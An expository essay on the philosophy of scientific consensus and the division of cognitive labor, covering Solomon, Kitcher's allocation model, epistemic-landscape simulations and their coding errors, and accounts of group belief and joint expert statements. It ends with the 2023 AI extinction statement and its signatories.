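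The evidence that ended the dispute was largely magnetic. Volcanic rocks preserve a record of the earth's magnetic field from the time they cooled, and this record suggested that the continents had moved. In 1963 geophysicists explained the magnetic stripes on either side of deep-sea ridges as the result of new seafloor forming at the ridge and spreading outward while the earth's field reversed from time to time. Specialists in ancient magnetism tended to accept drift first, followed by oceanographers, seismologists, experts on rock layers and finally geologists who worked on the continents. Scientists whose own results had seemed to count against drift held out longer, including Maurice Ewing's group at the Lamont observatory in New York, which changed its mind in 1966 and 1967. The bandwagon effect and conferences with vivid visual displays won over others.

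According to Solomon, the consensus on plate tectonics was justified because the theory had successes in every branch of geology. But no individual geologist accepted it after impartially reviewing all of those successes. Each was persuaded by whatever evidence was most accessible, and only the community as a whole chose the theory for its overall success.

*Predictive Networks and the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, a dissertation, attributes the theory's rapid rise to its remarkable predictive successes, which is a more traditional explanation. Solomon agrees that the successes were necessary, so the disagreement is about how much else was needed. The order in which specialists accepted the theory doesn't settle this, because it would be much the same if everyone had been perfectly rational and knew their own field best. An expert on rock layers, for example, had good reason to wait until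 the specialists in magnetism had decided whether their measurements could be trusted.

Oreskes, who has also written a history of the dispute, objects in *The devil is in the (historical) details* that arguably no theory has ever met Solomon's standard for consensus, including plate tectonics. Oreskes is surely right if "all the successes" means explaining everything in a field, but the standard is more reasonable if it means that no rival has a success the winning theory lacks. Solomon's treatment of quantum mechanics suggests the latter reading. Solomon thinks physicists settled on the Copenhagen interpretation around 1930 largely because of authority and intellectual fashion, but that they may have lost nothing by it, since the rival theories had no empirical successes of their own.

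Geneticists were less lucky. By the 1950s most of them agreed that the DNA in the nucleus controls the cell, but this didn't explain the old puzzle of how cells with the same chromosomes become so different. French biologists had kept studying inheritance outside the nucleus, partly to compete with the dominant Americans, and Boris Ephrussi's work in this area later helped to solve the puzzle. But institutions, industry and the eugenics movement in the United States had all supported the nuclear view, so geneticists took many years to absorb the findings of Barbara McClintock and Ruth Sager. Solomon thinks they have lost some of Tracy Sonneborn's work altogether. This is her best evidence that premature consensus does harm. Drift shows the benefits of dissent more than the harm of agreement, because it had defenders throughout the decades when it was out of favor.

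### The NIH consensus conferences

From 1977 to 2013 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, held conferences to produce consensus statements on disputed medical questions. *Explicating different ways of consensus making* (Kosolosky and Van Bouwel, 2014) describes the procedure as a kind of court. The panel members were respected in their own fields but had no financial or career interest in the topic. They heard from about 21 speakers, three of whom presented a systematic review of the literature, and then held public discussions. They had less than three days to produce a statement.

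Solomon argues that such conferences do little for science. As Miller summarizes her objection, a consensus statement is premature when the evidence is insufficient and redundant when the evidence is clear. A conference is useful only in between, when the evidence is sufficient but its meaning is not yet obvious, and the NIH usually missed that moment. One of her examples is the 1994 conference on *Helicobacter pylori*, the bacterium behind many stomach ulcers, which took place after the important clinical trials, when researchers and many prominent clinicians had already agreed on treating it with antibiotics. The other is a 2002 conference on hepatitis C, which she says repeated what the US Food and Drug Administration had recommended a year earlier. Both conferences were held too late, so they support her claim that consensus statements are redundant but not that they are premature.

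Solomon also distrusts the procedure, which could keep out commercial pressure and panelists' attachment to their own research, but not peer pressure, a persuasive speaker's influence or the effects of a late night. Nobody had checked whether the panels' conclusions were more accurate than those of other methods. She would prefer experts to give their judgments independently, or analysts to combine the results of all the studies statistically in a meta-analysis. She thinks the conferences were mainly a ritual that gave authority to existing knowledge and helped spread it.

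Kosolosky and Van Bouwel reply that she chose two conferences out of more than 150 without showing that they were typical. They also distinguish an academic consensus, which experts in a field reach among themselves, from an interface consensus, which scientists reach with doctors, patients and officials about what to do. An interface consensus has to be adequate as well as accurate, meaning that it must answer its users' questions. They compare it to a map of the Paris Metro, which gets distances wrong but is more useful to passengers than a perfectly accurate map.

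The hepatitis conference shows the difference. According to Kosolosky and Van Bouwel, the FDA had approved the drug ribavirin as an appropriate treatment. The NIH panel considered which treatment was best, and found that response rates were highest when doctors combined ribavirin with a long-acting form of interferon. It also considered which patients to treat and how to prevent transmission. The ulcer panel recommended antibiotics for infected patients with ulcers, but found too little evidence to treat infected people without ulcers, and called for trials. By calling for trials, a conference can point researchers to questions they have neglected.

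This is a good answer to the claim that the conferences merely repeated what experts already knew. It is less effective against Solomon's complaint about accuracy, because a panel can address useful questions and still answer them badly. It also doesn't show that a panel had to meet, since a well-written review could have covered the same five or six questions. Solomon largely agrees with her critics that conferences are appropriate for policy, where people have to act together. An American panel in 1977 and a Danish one in 1983 reached different conclusions about breast cancer screening, and she attributes such differences to countries' different resources and values.

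Stegenga (2014), in *Three Criteria for Consensus Conferences*, looks for a way to judge a conference without already knowing the right answer. Usually nobody can check its conclusion against the truth, since any new test would just be more evidence for the conference to consider. He therefore proposes three criteria for any method of combining evidence:

- **Inclusivity:** it should take in all the available evidence, as a person with blurry vision should still use their eyes as well as their ears.
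- **Constraint:** it should narrow the range of conclusions that different people draw.
- **Evidential complexity:** it should consider the quality and relevance of each study. An average over animal, cell and human studies says little about a chemical's danger to children if the human studies included only adults.

A group could easily satisfy constraint by adopting the opinion of its oldest member, so the criterion is worthless without inclusivity and evidential complexity. Stegenga finds that conferences readily meet those two criteria but do worse on constraint. This partly supports Solomon, since a method that leaves opinions spread out is a poor way to settle a dispute. But her alternative, meta-analysis, does not guarantee agreement either. Stegenga notes that even studies of a single kind have many features that reasonable people can rank differently.

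Independent judgments have another weakness, because adding them up preserves any bias they share as faithfully as it preserves information. Kosolosky and Van Bouwel quote the philosopher Alison Wylie, who makes this point and cites a study in which professors judged a fictitious job applicant. Two thirds would have hired "Mark Miller", but fewer than half would have hired "Karen Miller", whose résumé was identical. Discussion might have exposed the prejudice, although experiments on group discussion give mixed results.

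### Who would distribute the effort?

Solomon doesn't expect scientists to spread their effort well without intervention. She wants science administrators to use conferences and targeted grants and prizes, and to make neglected approaches more attractive. Philip Kitcher, by contrast, has a mathematical model in which scientists' desire for credit can help produce a good spread.

Wylie and Helen Longino object that Solomon doesn't explain how this would work. According to Miller, Wylie argues that the social factors that spoil discussion would also spoil the distribution of decision vectors. A famous professor who can silence a panel can probably also influence a grant committee. Longino, who has proposed norms for open criticism in science, thinks we should be able to tell from a theory of consensus whom to trust in a dispute. Both think Solomon can't answer such questions because she doesn't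 analyze how decision vectors affect scientists' interactions.

Rolin and Wray add the practical difficulty that scientists seldom report their non-empirical motives, and some hide their ties to industry or religious groups. Solomon counts the religious beliefs of the captain of the *Beagle* among the influences on Darwin's acceptance of natural selection, and no funding agency could have adjusted for that. Rolin and Wray conclude that funders should support unpopular theories that have some empirical success, which they can do without studying anyone's motives.

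They also reject Solomon's leniency toward individuals. In their view, scientists have a duty to defend or revise their reasons when challenged, and a field in which nobody could defend the shared hypothesis would not be rational. Mill made a similar complaint about people who hold the truth as a prejudice.

These objections seriously weaken the rule that non-empirical influences should be equal, because hardly anyone could apply it except in obvious cases such as industry funding. They are less serious for the rule that effort should roughly follow empirical success. That rule still requires someone to count successes, and it is unclear whether Wegener's matching fossils, for instance, were one success or twenty. But a funder can follow it without an exact count by making sure that a theory with a real success of its own doesn't lose all its support.

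### What should non-experts do?

If consensus has no special standing, a parent deciding whether to vaccinate a child may need another reason to trust experts. Solomon, in *Scientific consensus needs dissent*, gives the fairly conventional one that experts are more likely to be right than non-experts. She says their agreement can be additional evidence, though never proof. Laypeople also need reason to believe that the experts are trying to further knowledge, she adds. With vaccines, laypeople may reasonably worry about biased research by drug companies and the history of testing medical technologies on marginalized groups.

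This brings her closer to Tucker and Miller than her earlier work suggests. It also makes her strict standard for consensus of little direct use to the parent, who can't tell whether one theory has all the empirical successes. But the parent can find out whether the dissenters have produced any successful research of their own. Solomon cites Oreskes's finding that those who publicly rejected the consensus on climate change had not contributed to the peer-reviewed literature on climate science. This check is useful, but less reliable in a field whose journals favor the majority.

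Doctors have a stronger reason to want consensus, because they can't divide a patient's treatment among rival theories in proportion to each theory's successes. According to the abstract of *Commentary from Miriam Solomon* (2022), Solomon criticized consensus as an aim of science in 2001, but appreciated its importance in medicine in her 2015 book on medical knowledge.

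## The case for dividing researchers among rival theories

A research community can test several theories at once. Kitcher (1990) argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* that it often should, even when all its members agree on which theory is best.

Kitcher's example comes from chemistry. In 1774 almost every chemist in Europe favored the phlogiston theory of burning. By 1804 chemists had abandoned it for Antoine Lavoisier's theory. Kitcher imagines that just before noon on April 23, 1787, the evidence gave the phlogiston theory a probability of 0.51 and Lavoisier's theory 0.49, and that at noon Lavoisier performed an experiment that reversed the two figures. If every chemist worked on the better-supported theory, all of them would have worked on phlogiston that morning and switched to Lavoisier's theory once the news spread.

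Each chemist's choice looks reasonable, but Kitcher calls this a badly run community, because everyone is working on one theory when its rival is almost as likely to be right. A choice that is rational for each scientist can fail to give the community its best chance of finding the truth. Joseph Priestley, for example, was still defending phlogiston in the 1790s, when only a handful of chemists agreed with him. Kitcher accepts that this was probably unreasonable of Priestley, but thinks it was no bad thing for chemistry that somebody kept giving the theory a chance. He takes a similar view of the few geologists who stuck with continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s.

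Philosophers had already disagreed about this in general terms. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) contrasts Thomas Kuhn, who thought a mature field needs a single shared framework to make progress, with Imre Lakatos, who thought science should always be a competition between research programs. Kitcher added a model that shows when each of them is right.

### Two ways to find a molecule

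Kitcher starts with rival methods, because the mathematics is simpler than for rival theories. Some chemists want to discover the structure of an important molecule as quickly as possible. They can use X-ray photographs to rule out possible structures, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more promising. When n people work on a method, its chance of success is

p(1 − e^(−kn))

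where p is the method's potential, meaning its chance of success with unlimited labor, and k is how quickly it responds to effort. If k is 0.1, one person achieves about 10% of the method's potential, ten people achieve 63% and thirty achieve 95%. Each new person adds less than the one before.

Let p₁ be the potential of X-rays, p₂ the potential of model-building and N the total number of chemists. At the best split, one more person would add the same amount to either method, since otherwise the community could gain by moving somebody. If n people use X-rays, this means that

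p₁ke^(−kn) = p₂ke^(−k(N − n))

and taking logarithms gives

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2k

Suppose there are 40 chemists, k is 0.1, and the potentials are 0.5 for X-rays and 0.3 for model-building. The formula gives 22.6, so about 23 chemists should use X-rays and 17 should build models. Their chance of finding the structure is 0.45 + 0.25, or about 0.70, compared with 0.49 if all 40 use X-rays. Moving 17 chemists from X-rays to model-building lowers the X-ray method's chance of success by just 0.04 and adds a 0.25 chance of success through models.

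Kitcher can add the two chances because he assumes at most one of the methods will work. If each method could work independently of the other, the best split would be 24 and 16, and the chance of at least one success would be about 0.59. Dividing the chemists would still raise the chance of success, but by less.

Dividing researchers stops being worthwhile once ln p₁ − ln p₂ is as large as kN. For 40 chemists, X-rays would have to be about 55 times as promising as model-building before everyone should use them. With only five chemists, all of them should use X-rays even with the original figures, because the better method would still have plenty for a fifth person to do. All 40 should also use X-rays if k were only 0.01, so that extra people made little difference to either method. Viola therefore reads the model as supporting Kuhn when a field has too few scientists to exploit its best method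 fully, and Lakatos in many other cases.

For theories, Kitcher compares a field that bets everything on the more probable theory with one that gives both theories enough people for a fair trial. He assigns a value of 1 to the outcome in which everyone has been developing the true theory, and −1 to the outcome in which everyone has been developing the false one. A divided field gains a value u, which is less than 1, if the true theory overcomes its outstanding problems, and nothing if it doesn't. If s is the chance that a true theory will overcome its problems, dividing the field is better when

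s × u > the difference between the two theories' probabilities

In the phlogiston story, the two probabilities differ by only 0.02, so almost any realistic values of s and u favor division. If the probabilities were 0.95 and 0.05, division would require s × u to exceed 0.9, a very demanding condition. The argument is therefore strong when the rival theories are about equally probable, but weak when the question is nearly settled. The comparison is somewhat unfair to division, however, because Kitcher assumes that a united field with the true theory is certain to solve its problems, while a divided field may fail. He also makes what he calls the "very optimistic" assumption that a false theory never overcomes all its difficulties, so a fair trial can't favor the false theory.

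### How a prize can divide a field

No one can assign chemists to methods. If they all want to use the method most likely to work, they will all use X-rays. Kitcher therefore imagines a more selfish community, whose members want to win a prize for the discovery. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of winning.

When all 40 chemists use X-rays, each has about a 1.2% chance of the prize. The first to switch to model-building has a 2.9% chance, so somebody will switch. Others will follow until nobody can gain by switching, which leaves 27 using X-rays and 13 building models. The community's chance of success is then 0.68, close to the best possible 0.70. The selfish chemists do far better than the high-minded ones.

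This doesn't always work. Some methods may achieve very little until enough people work on them. Suppose each method needs 12 people to reach its full potential and the first few make slow progress. With one of the curves Kitcher uses for such cases, a chemist who left the X-ray group alone would cut their chance of the prize from 1.25% to about 0.6%, so nobody would leave. But if the head of a laboratory moved six people together, each of them would have a 2.5% chance. Others would then join them until 25 people were using X-rays and 15 were building models, enough for both methods to reach their full potential. Kitcher concludes that some local autocracy, with lab directors who can redirect their graduate students, may make science more flexible.

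*The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens 2003) applies this reasoning to a real institution. Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets all the credit, however close the rivals were. Strevens explains the rule as a way of allocating researchers among programs so that society benefits as much as possible. Finding a molecule's structure a second time is worth little, so there is no reason to reward it. The rule leads some scientists to try the less popular program, but it draws more of them to the stronger one than would a scheme that rewarded people for what they added to their program's chances. In the example of the 40 chemists, the rule puts four more people on X-rays than Kitcher's best split. Part of this shift is useful if both methods could work, since some of the model-builders' successes would then be redundant.

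Credit can also distort research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) lists several ways this could happen. Scientists might put too much work into futile hypotheses, credit might go to people with good connections instead of those who were first, and competition for credit might lower the quality of research. Kitcher's model leaves out the last two problems, because the prize can't go to the wrong person and his chemists can't win it with careless work.

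### Nobody knows the odds

A chemist in these models has to know how many people are using each method and how likely the method is to succeed with any given number of them. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, argue that real scientists rarely know either. They also doubt that a probability of success such as 0.3 can be an objective fact about a project. Phlogiston was never going to explain chemical reactions, so its objective chance of success was zero. The probabilities must therefore be scientists' own estimates, which may differ.

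Muldoon and Weisberg simulated 500 scientists choosing between two projects to test how much it matters whether they can see what their colleagues are working on. Both projects had the same maximum chance of success, but the harder one needed more people to reach it. When the scientists could see everyone's choices, most sensibly chose the harder project. When they could see only their nearer colleagues' choices, most chose the easier one, and when their view was very limited, all of them did. A scientist who sees only a few colleagues doesn't realize how crowded the easier project is.

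Wrong estimates of the projects' difficulty seem to do much less damage than ignorance of what colleagues are doing. In one set of runs, the true values for how easily the projects responded to effort were 0.02 and 0.03, and the scientists' estimates varied around them with a standard deviation of 0.02. Many of these estimates must have been nearly useless, yet only 7% of the scientists ended up on the wrong project. Making the easier project even easier raised that share to almost 12%. Muldoon and Weisberg add that the priority rule could make the crowding worse, because it already draws people to the stronger project, and might leave the weaker one with nobody.

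Kitcher had anticipated part of this objection. He replied that exact probabilities idealize the rough sense scientists do have that a method is overcrowded or needs a certain number of people to get anywhere. The arithmetic partly supports him. In the original example, any number of X-ray users between 15 and 30 gives the community at least a 0.66 chance of success, so a rough guess is good enough. A rough guess is riskier when a method needs many people to get started. Three people working on a method that needs 12 would achieve only about 16% of its potential, so a funder who kept a token group on every rival might get very little for the money.

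Disagreement about the odds may even make the prize unnecessary. Viola cites Goldman's point that scientists often estimate a method's chances differently, so they may spread out even if each chooses the method that seems most likely to work. Viola adds that they could also all agree on the wrong method, in which case ambition would still be useful. Viola also stresses that an expert in one technique may need a lot of time to learn another. The best time to influence the division of labor is therefore when universities train and hire new scientists.

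### Scientists on a landscape

In an earlier model, scientists don't need to know the odds. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) represented a research topic as a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each square is an approach, which combines a question, instruments, methods and background theories. Its height represents how important the findings from that approach would be. Most approaches are worthless, so most of the grid is flat, with two hills.

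The simulated scientists start on the plain and know only what they find as they move and, in some cases, what others have found nearby. "Controls" ignore their colleagues and climb when they come to a slope. "Followers" prefer the best nearby square that someone has visited, while "mavericks" prefer squares that nobody has visited.

Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99% of runs, in an average of 80 rounds. Ten controls found both in 95% of runs, but took about 6,000 rounds on average, and ten followers never found both. A group of 400 followers explored only 17% of the two hills, which rose to 28% when ten mavericks joined them. Ten mavericks on their own explored about 12% of the hills, which is enough to account for the whole increase, but Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks stimulate followers. They also assumed that being a maverick takes more resources, and argued that the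 best community would have many followers and a few mavericks.

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, inspected the computer code and found serious mistakes. The followers' code used "greater than or equal to" instead of "greater than", so a follower alone on the plain would move back and forth between two squares forever. The controls stood still 98% of the time on the plain.

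Once Alexander and colleagues had corrected the code, mavericks no longer helped followers. A group of 100 followers explored 23% of the hills alone and 21% alongside 50 mavericks. Controls, who ignored their colleagues, now did better than mavericks, who deliberately avoided their colleagues' approaches. In 200 rounds, 200 controls explored 84% of the hills, while 200 mavericks explored 51%.

*Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* reports that the original results can be reproduced in another programming language, but that small changes to the rules the simulated scientists follow can alter the results considerably. The replication offers little reassurance, since a new program can reproduce the mistakes of an old one.

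Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, argues that even taken at face value, the original results don't show that a mixture is better, because a community made up entirely of mavericks did best. Thoma also thinks the followers' rule is implausible because it has them repeat work that others have already done, which gains nothing in the model. When the economist John Hicks followed John Maynard Keynes's lead in the 1930s, he built on Keynes's *General Theory* rather than repeating it. In Thoma's own model, some scientists explore new areas while others do new work close to what has already succeeded. A mixture of the two then does best, provided that scientists can change topics fairly easily and know about work unlike their own. The more flexible and better informed they are, the more they gain from the mixture.

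In *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, Pöyhönen (2016) found that slowing exploration even slightly could remove the mavericks' lead. When scientists had to wait ten rounds each time they entered an unexplored square, an equal mixture of mavericks and followers reached important areas faster than mavericks alone. Pöyhönen then built a model in which scientists gradually use up an approach and differ in how readily they adopt a more successful colleague's approach. On smooth hills, how readily they did so made almost no difference. On rugged ground full of dead ends, scientists who readily learned from others did about twice as much useful work in 400 rounds as those who mostly worked alone, and a mixed group fell in between. The advantage there came from learning from colleagues, and diversity in itself added nothing.

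Alexander and colleagues also tried rugged landscapes, in which the value of one belief depends on which others a scientist holds. Copying colleagues' discoveries made no difference to the final result when similar sets of beliefs had unrelated values, but sped up progress when their values were related. Scientists can't know which kind of landscape they face before they have explored it, so they can't tell in advance whether copying will help.

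These models are therefore poor evidence for any particular mixture of scientists. They also assume that scientists with the same evidence agree on how valuable an approach is, an assumption that *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* questions. Measurements of real groups don't settle the matter either. According to *The Diversity Gap*, a review, studies in psychology and the behavioral sciences sometimes find that diversity improves knowledge, but often find no effect or a negative one. Kitcher's basic argument still holds because it needs only diminishing returns. If the fortieth person working on a method adds less than the first person working on its rival would, someone should work on the rival.

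### Working on a theory without believing it

A field can divide its effort among rival theories and still aim for consensus on what to believe, because believing a theory is different from pursuing it. The philosopher Larry Laudan also drew this distinction.

Kitcher thinks this is too hasty. For a scientist who aims only to hold true beliefs, working on a theory that is probably false seems a bad strategy. The choice begins to make sense only when the scientist belongs to a community and cares about what it finds out, or about a prize. This is a fair point about motives, but it doesn't show that belief and pursuit have to go together. In Kitcher's own example, all 40 chemists agree that X-rays are more promising, and 13 of them still build models because they want the prize.

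A consensus leaves more room for divided effort when it is less certain. A field can agree that one theory is probably true and still have good reason to work on a rival with a 20% chance of being true. If its members agree that the rival has no chance, then under Kitcher's formulas they have no reason to work on it. If they are wrong, nobody will be working on a theory that could turn out to be true.

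Scientists who don't believe a theory may also give up on it too soon. Viola quotes Karl Popper's warning that if scientists give in to criticism too easily, they will never find out where the real power of their theories lies. Ambition is not a reliable substitute for belief. In Kitcher's model of theory choice, scientists want to be remembered as early champions of the winning theory, and they divide roughly in proportion to the theories' probabilities. A rival with a 5% chance would attract two scientists out of 40, which may be too few to make progress. A funder who wanted to give such a theory a fair trial would have to pay for a larger group or rely on a few stubborn believers.

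Paying some researchers to work on a minority theory need not weaken the consensus, because they could openly say they expect the majority to be right. But anyone who judged opinion in the field by counting papers might easily mistake their work for dissent.

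## What a joint expert statement expresses

Someone who wants to know what experts in a field think, and doesn't trust a count of the field's papers, can look for a joint statement, such as a panel's report or an open letter signed by several hundred researchers. Experts often believe the statements they put their names to, as most readers will assume, but a group can also issue a statement that few of its members believe.

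### What it takes for a group to believe something

On the simplest account, a group believes something when most of its members do. Philosophers call this the summative view, because it adds up individual beliefs. Anthony Quinton, who gave a well-known version in 1975, thought that to call the working class determined to resist a law is only to say that all or most workers are determined to resist it. If he is right, a panel of twelve toxicologists believes that a drug is safe only if at least seven of them do. A stricter version also requires the members to know that they agree.

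In 1987 the philosopher Margaret Gilbert argued against the summative view in *Modelling collective belief*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* supports her argument with an example. A company appoints the same people to two committees, one on office dress and one on the phone system. They all think spandex pants are unsuitable for the office, and they all know they agree. The dress committee may well hold this view as a committee, but it would be odd to attribute it to the phone committee.

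A shared belief isn't enough for a group to hold a view, and it may not be necessary either. Schwengerer (2022), in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief*, imagines a board whose members each rank Maggie second or third among the candidates for a job. They settle on her as a compromise, so the board's view is that Maggie is the best candidate, although no member thinks so. Some philosophers still defend a summative view, as Broncano-Berrocal does in *Pluralistic Summativism about Group Belief*, but cases like this are common enough in committee work that it is risky to rely on that view to infer what a panel's members think.

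### Gilbert's joint commitment

On Gilbert's account, people believe something collectively when they have jointly committed themselves to believing it as a body. Each must show openly that they are ready to be committed along with the others, and they must all know that everyone has done so. A murmur of agreement is often enough to show this readiness. From then on, as Gilbert and Pilchman explain in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*, they must try to act like a single believer whenever they speak as members of the group.

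Under this joint commitment, a panel member speaking for the panel has a duty not to flatly contradict its conclusion, though she can say "personally, I doubt it". If she does contradict it, the others are entitled to rebuke her. She can't free herself by changing her mind, because a joint commitment normally ends only when everyone agrees to end it. Gilbert holds that even someone who joined under pressure is bound.

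None of these conditions requires any member to believe the claim. One member may go along with it to end the meeting, and another to please a powerful colleague.

The account fits a panel of fifteen people better than a large organization, because most of the organization's members never expressed a readiness to do anything. The philosopher Raimo Tuomela therefore requires joint acceptance only from a group's "operative members", those with the authority to set its view, and holds that the rest ought to go along with that view. On his account, a report could become the view of a national academy even if most members had never read it.

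Gilbert has also applied her account to whole scientific fields. She thinks outsiders can bring about scientific change partly because they have no duty to avoid questioning what a field collectively believes. Andersen (2017) disputes this explanation, using the history of a famous mathematical proof. It is also hard to say when thousands of physicists, most of whom have never met, would have made such a commitment to each other.

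### Belief or acceptance?

K. Brad Wray, Tuomela and others say that what Gilbert describes is real but isn't belief. Like Jonathan Cohen, Wray holds that people can choose what they accept but not what they believe. Gilbert's committees adopt their views by agreement and with goals in mind, so Wray thinks they only accept those views. He adds that if the views were beliefs, groups would seem irrational, because they would keep changing their beliefs for reasons unrelated to the truth.

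In *Belief and acceptance as features of groups* (2002), Gilbert objects that her critics start from individual belief and then require group belief to match it, without asking whether the two might differ. She also argues that some collective beliefs can't be acceptance, because the group never chose them. With Pilchman, she gives the example of six strangers in a train compartment. One says it's far too stuffy, and the others murmur agreement. They now have a collective belief, but they became a group only by agreeing, so no group existed beforehand that could have decided to accept anything.

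The train example may show that not every collective belief is a choice, but it has little bearing on expert panels, which exist before they reach a conclusion and usually argue over its wording line by line. Wray's description fits panels better, and it is consistent with Miller's view that scientific consensus is a kind of acceptance. When a panel writes "we conclude", readers learn what its members are prepared to let stand as the panel's view, but not how many of them believe it.

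### Could a group jointly accept what it knows to be false?

In *Group Belief*, Jennifer Lackey uses groups that lie to raise a serious objection to joint acceptance as an account of group belief. Schwengerer quotes her main case, in which the directors of the tobacco company Philip Morris all believe the evidence that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer. Because of the money at stake, they jointly agree that the company's official position is that smoking is neither highly addictive nor harmful, and they state this in its advertisements.

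The company seems to be lying, which means stating something you believe to be false with the intention to deceive. But if a group believes whatever its members jointly accept, the company believes that smoking is safe, so its advertisements are sincere. Any board could then escape the charge of lying by voting to accept the claim it wants to make.

Schwengerer accepts that the company isn't lying and tries to explain why it still seems guilty. Either it has the evidence and fails to adjust its belief, or it has refused to accept evidence that a tobacco company ought to have. Both are failings, but the advertisements were wrong because people who knew the truth set out to deceive smokers, and neither failing accounts for that. Wray's view offers a simpler explanation, which is that the board accepted a claim its members disbelieved and the directors used the company to tell a lie.

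On Lackey's own account, a group believes something when a significant percentage of its operative members believe it and their combined reasons are not substantively incoherent, according to a review of her 2021 book, *The Epistemology of Groups*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. She describes a department that is unanimous about whom to hire, though half its members think the candidate is the best available and the other half think the candidate is the worst and want to ruin the department. If they learn that the candidate is an excellent teacher, it is unclear whether this supports or undermines the department's view.

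The reviewer answers that ordinary disagreements about reasons cause the same trouble. Suppose a government's advisers all think a foreign country is stable, some mainly because its economy is sound and others mainly because its politics are. Their reasons are compatible, so Lackey would say the group believes the country is stable. But if the economy then collapses, it is just as unclear whether the group still believes this. That may be a problem for Lackey's definition, and it is certainly a problem for anyone who has to use a joint statement that omits the reasons, because they can't tell how much of the agreement would remain if one reason turned out to be wrong.

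### The geneticists' report of 1956

In *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), the historian and philosopher of biology John Beatty studied a 1956 report by a panel of geneticists. The US National Academy of Sciences had asked the panel how much radiation people could safely receive, at the height of public concern about nuclear weapons. As Dellsén recounts in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, the report gave an agreed position on key issues, such as how much mutation different doses would probably cause, but left out how far the members disagreed about how uncertain the results were and how to calculate them. The members seem to have withheld this deliberately because they feared it would undermine their authority.

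The blog post *Masking Expert Disagreement* quotes Beatty on why experts might hide their disagreements. They may think the public is better off hearing one voice, as children are supposed to be when their parents settle their differences in private. They may also want to protect their standing as experts, since people who watch them argue may wonder whether any of them knows the answer. Experts with a good record of past advice could point to that instead, so those without one have more reason to hide their disagreements.

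Dellsén argues that hiding disagreement can be a mistake even for experts who want the public's trust. A group that agrees on a claim its evidence doesn't justify probably reaches agreement too easily, so it will tend to agree on related questions too. Open disagreement on those questions is therefore a sign that the group has high standards.

Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that the evidence justifies a panel's conclusion. Suppose panels with justified conclusions disagree about related questions 60% of the time, and panels with unjustified ones only 20% of the time. The reader's estimate should then rise to about 92% if the panel reports such disagreement, and fall to about 67% if it truthfully reports none.

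The geneticists are an awkward case for this argument, because they disagreed about how to calculate the results they reported and how uncertain those results were. A reader who knew this might reasonably have trusted the geneticists more but relied less on their figures, which would still have been better than not knowing. Under Beatty and Moore's proposal in *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, the panel would have disclosed its disagreement.

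### Reports, petitions and papers

The members of a panel normally draft their report or approve someone else's draft, and any of them can press for changes before it appears. The final wording may be nobody's first choice. By signing, members agree to let the text stand as the panel's view and accept roughly the duties Gilbert describes.

An organizer usually writes a petition's text, and most people first see it when they can only sign or decline. Signing commits them to what the text says, but if a signer later explains it in their own way, the other signatories have little right to complain. The summative view therefore suits petitions fairly well, as long as it covers only what the text asserts. Organizers who want many names also have a reason to keep the text short, since every extra claim gives someone a reason not to sign.

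Researchers control the text of their own papers, apart from changes that referees and editors demand. *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors* (Dang and Bright, 2021) argues that, even so, they need not believe their own conclusions.

Their main example is the physicist William Henry Bragg. From 1907 to 1912, Bragg defended the theory that X-rays and gamma rays consist of particles, each made of a positive and a negative charge bound together. Most physicists thought the rays were pulses in the ether, and the evidence as a whole favored that view. In 1910 Bragg admitted in a letter that he had no right to claim more than that his theory seemed "the best model to be devised at present". Two years later, an experiment showed that crystals diffract X-rays, which ruled the theory out. But the theory had led other physicists to do valuable research,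 and Bragg won a Nobel Prize in 1915 for work that grew out of his early studies of X-rays.

Dang and Bright also argue more generally that when researchers divide their labor among rival approaches, they will publish contradictory conclusions, which can't all be true. Allowing only true conclusions would therefore stop the process. Requiring authors to believe their conclusions would penalize those who know how often new findings in their field turn out to be wrong, since they have good reason to doubt their own. Dang and Bright propose a weaker rule, that authors should be able to say they would be justified in believing the conclusion if their only evidence were the new study, done properly, and the earlier work their field expects them to consult.

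The argument is convincing for new findings, though Bragg is not the clearest example of someone who published what he didn't believe, since his letter sounds as if he tentatively believed it. For papers with several authors, Dang and Bright consider a rule of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors that group authors should have "full confidence in the accuracy and integrity" of each other's work. They think it may require belief. But someone can be fully confident that her colleagues ran a trial honestly and still doubt that the drug works.

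Dang and Bright exclude statements addressed to governments or the public, such as the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and hold them to a different standard. This limit is important because a physicist who reads Bragg's paper knows it is one contribution to a debate, while an official who reads a panel's report will probably act on it.

### The 2023 statement on extinction

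On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement on "the risk of extinction from AI". It calls for the whole world to make reducing that risk a priority, along with other dangers on the scale of nuclear war and pandemics. Hundreds of people signed it. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their AI research, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Statement on AI Extinction* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also signed, but no executives from Meta did.

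The organizers wrote in a preamble that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes their hope that the statement would "open up discussion". Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, argued that governments should prepare before a disaster, as they had failed to do before COVID-19. Other signatories had wider concerns. In an interview carried by Michigan Public (2023), the roboticist Scott Niekum spoke of near-term effects on minority populations as well as later catastrophes.

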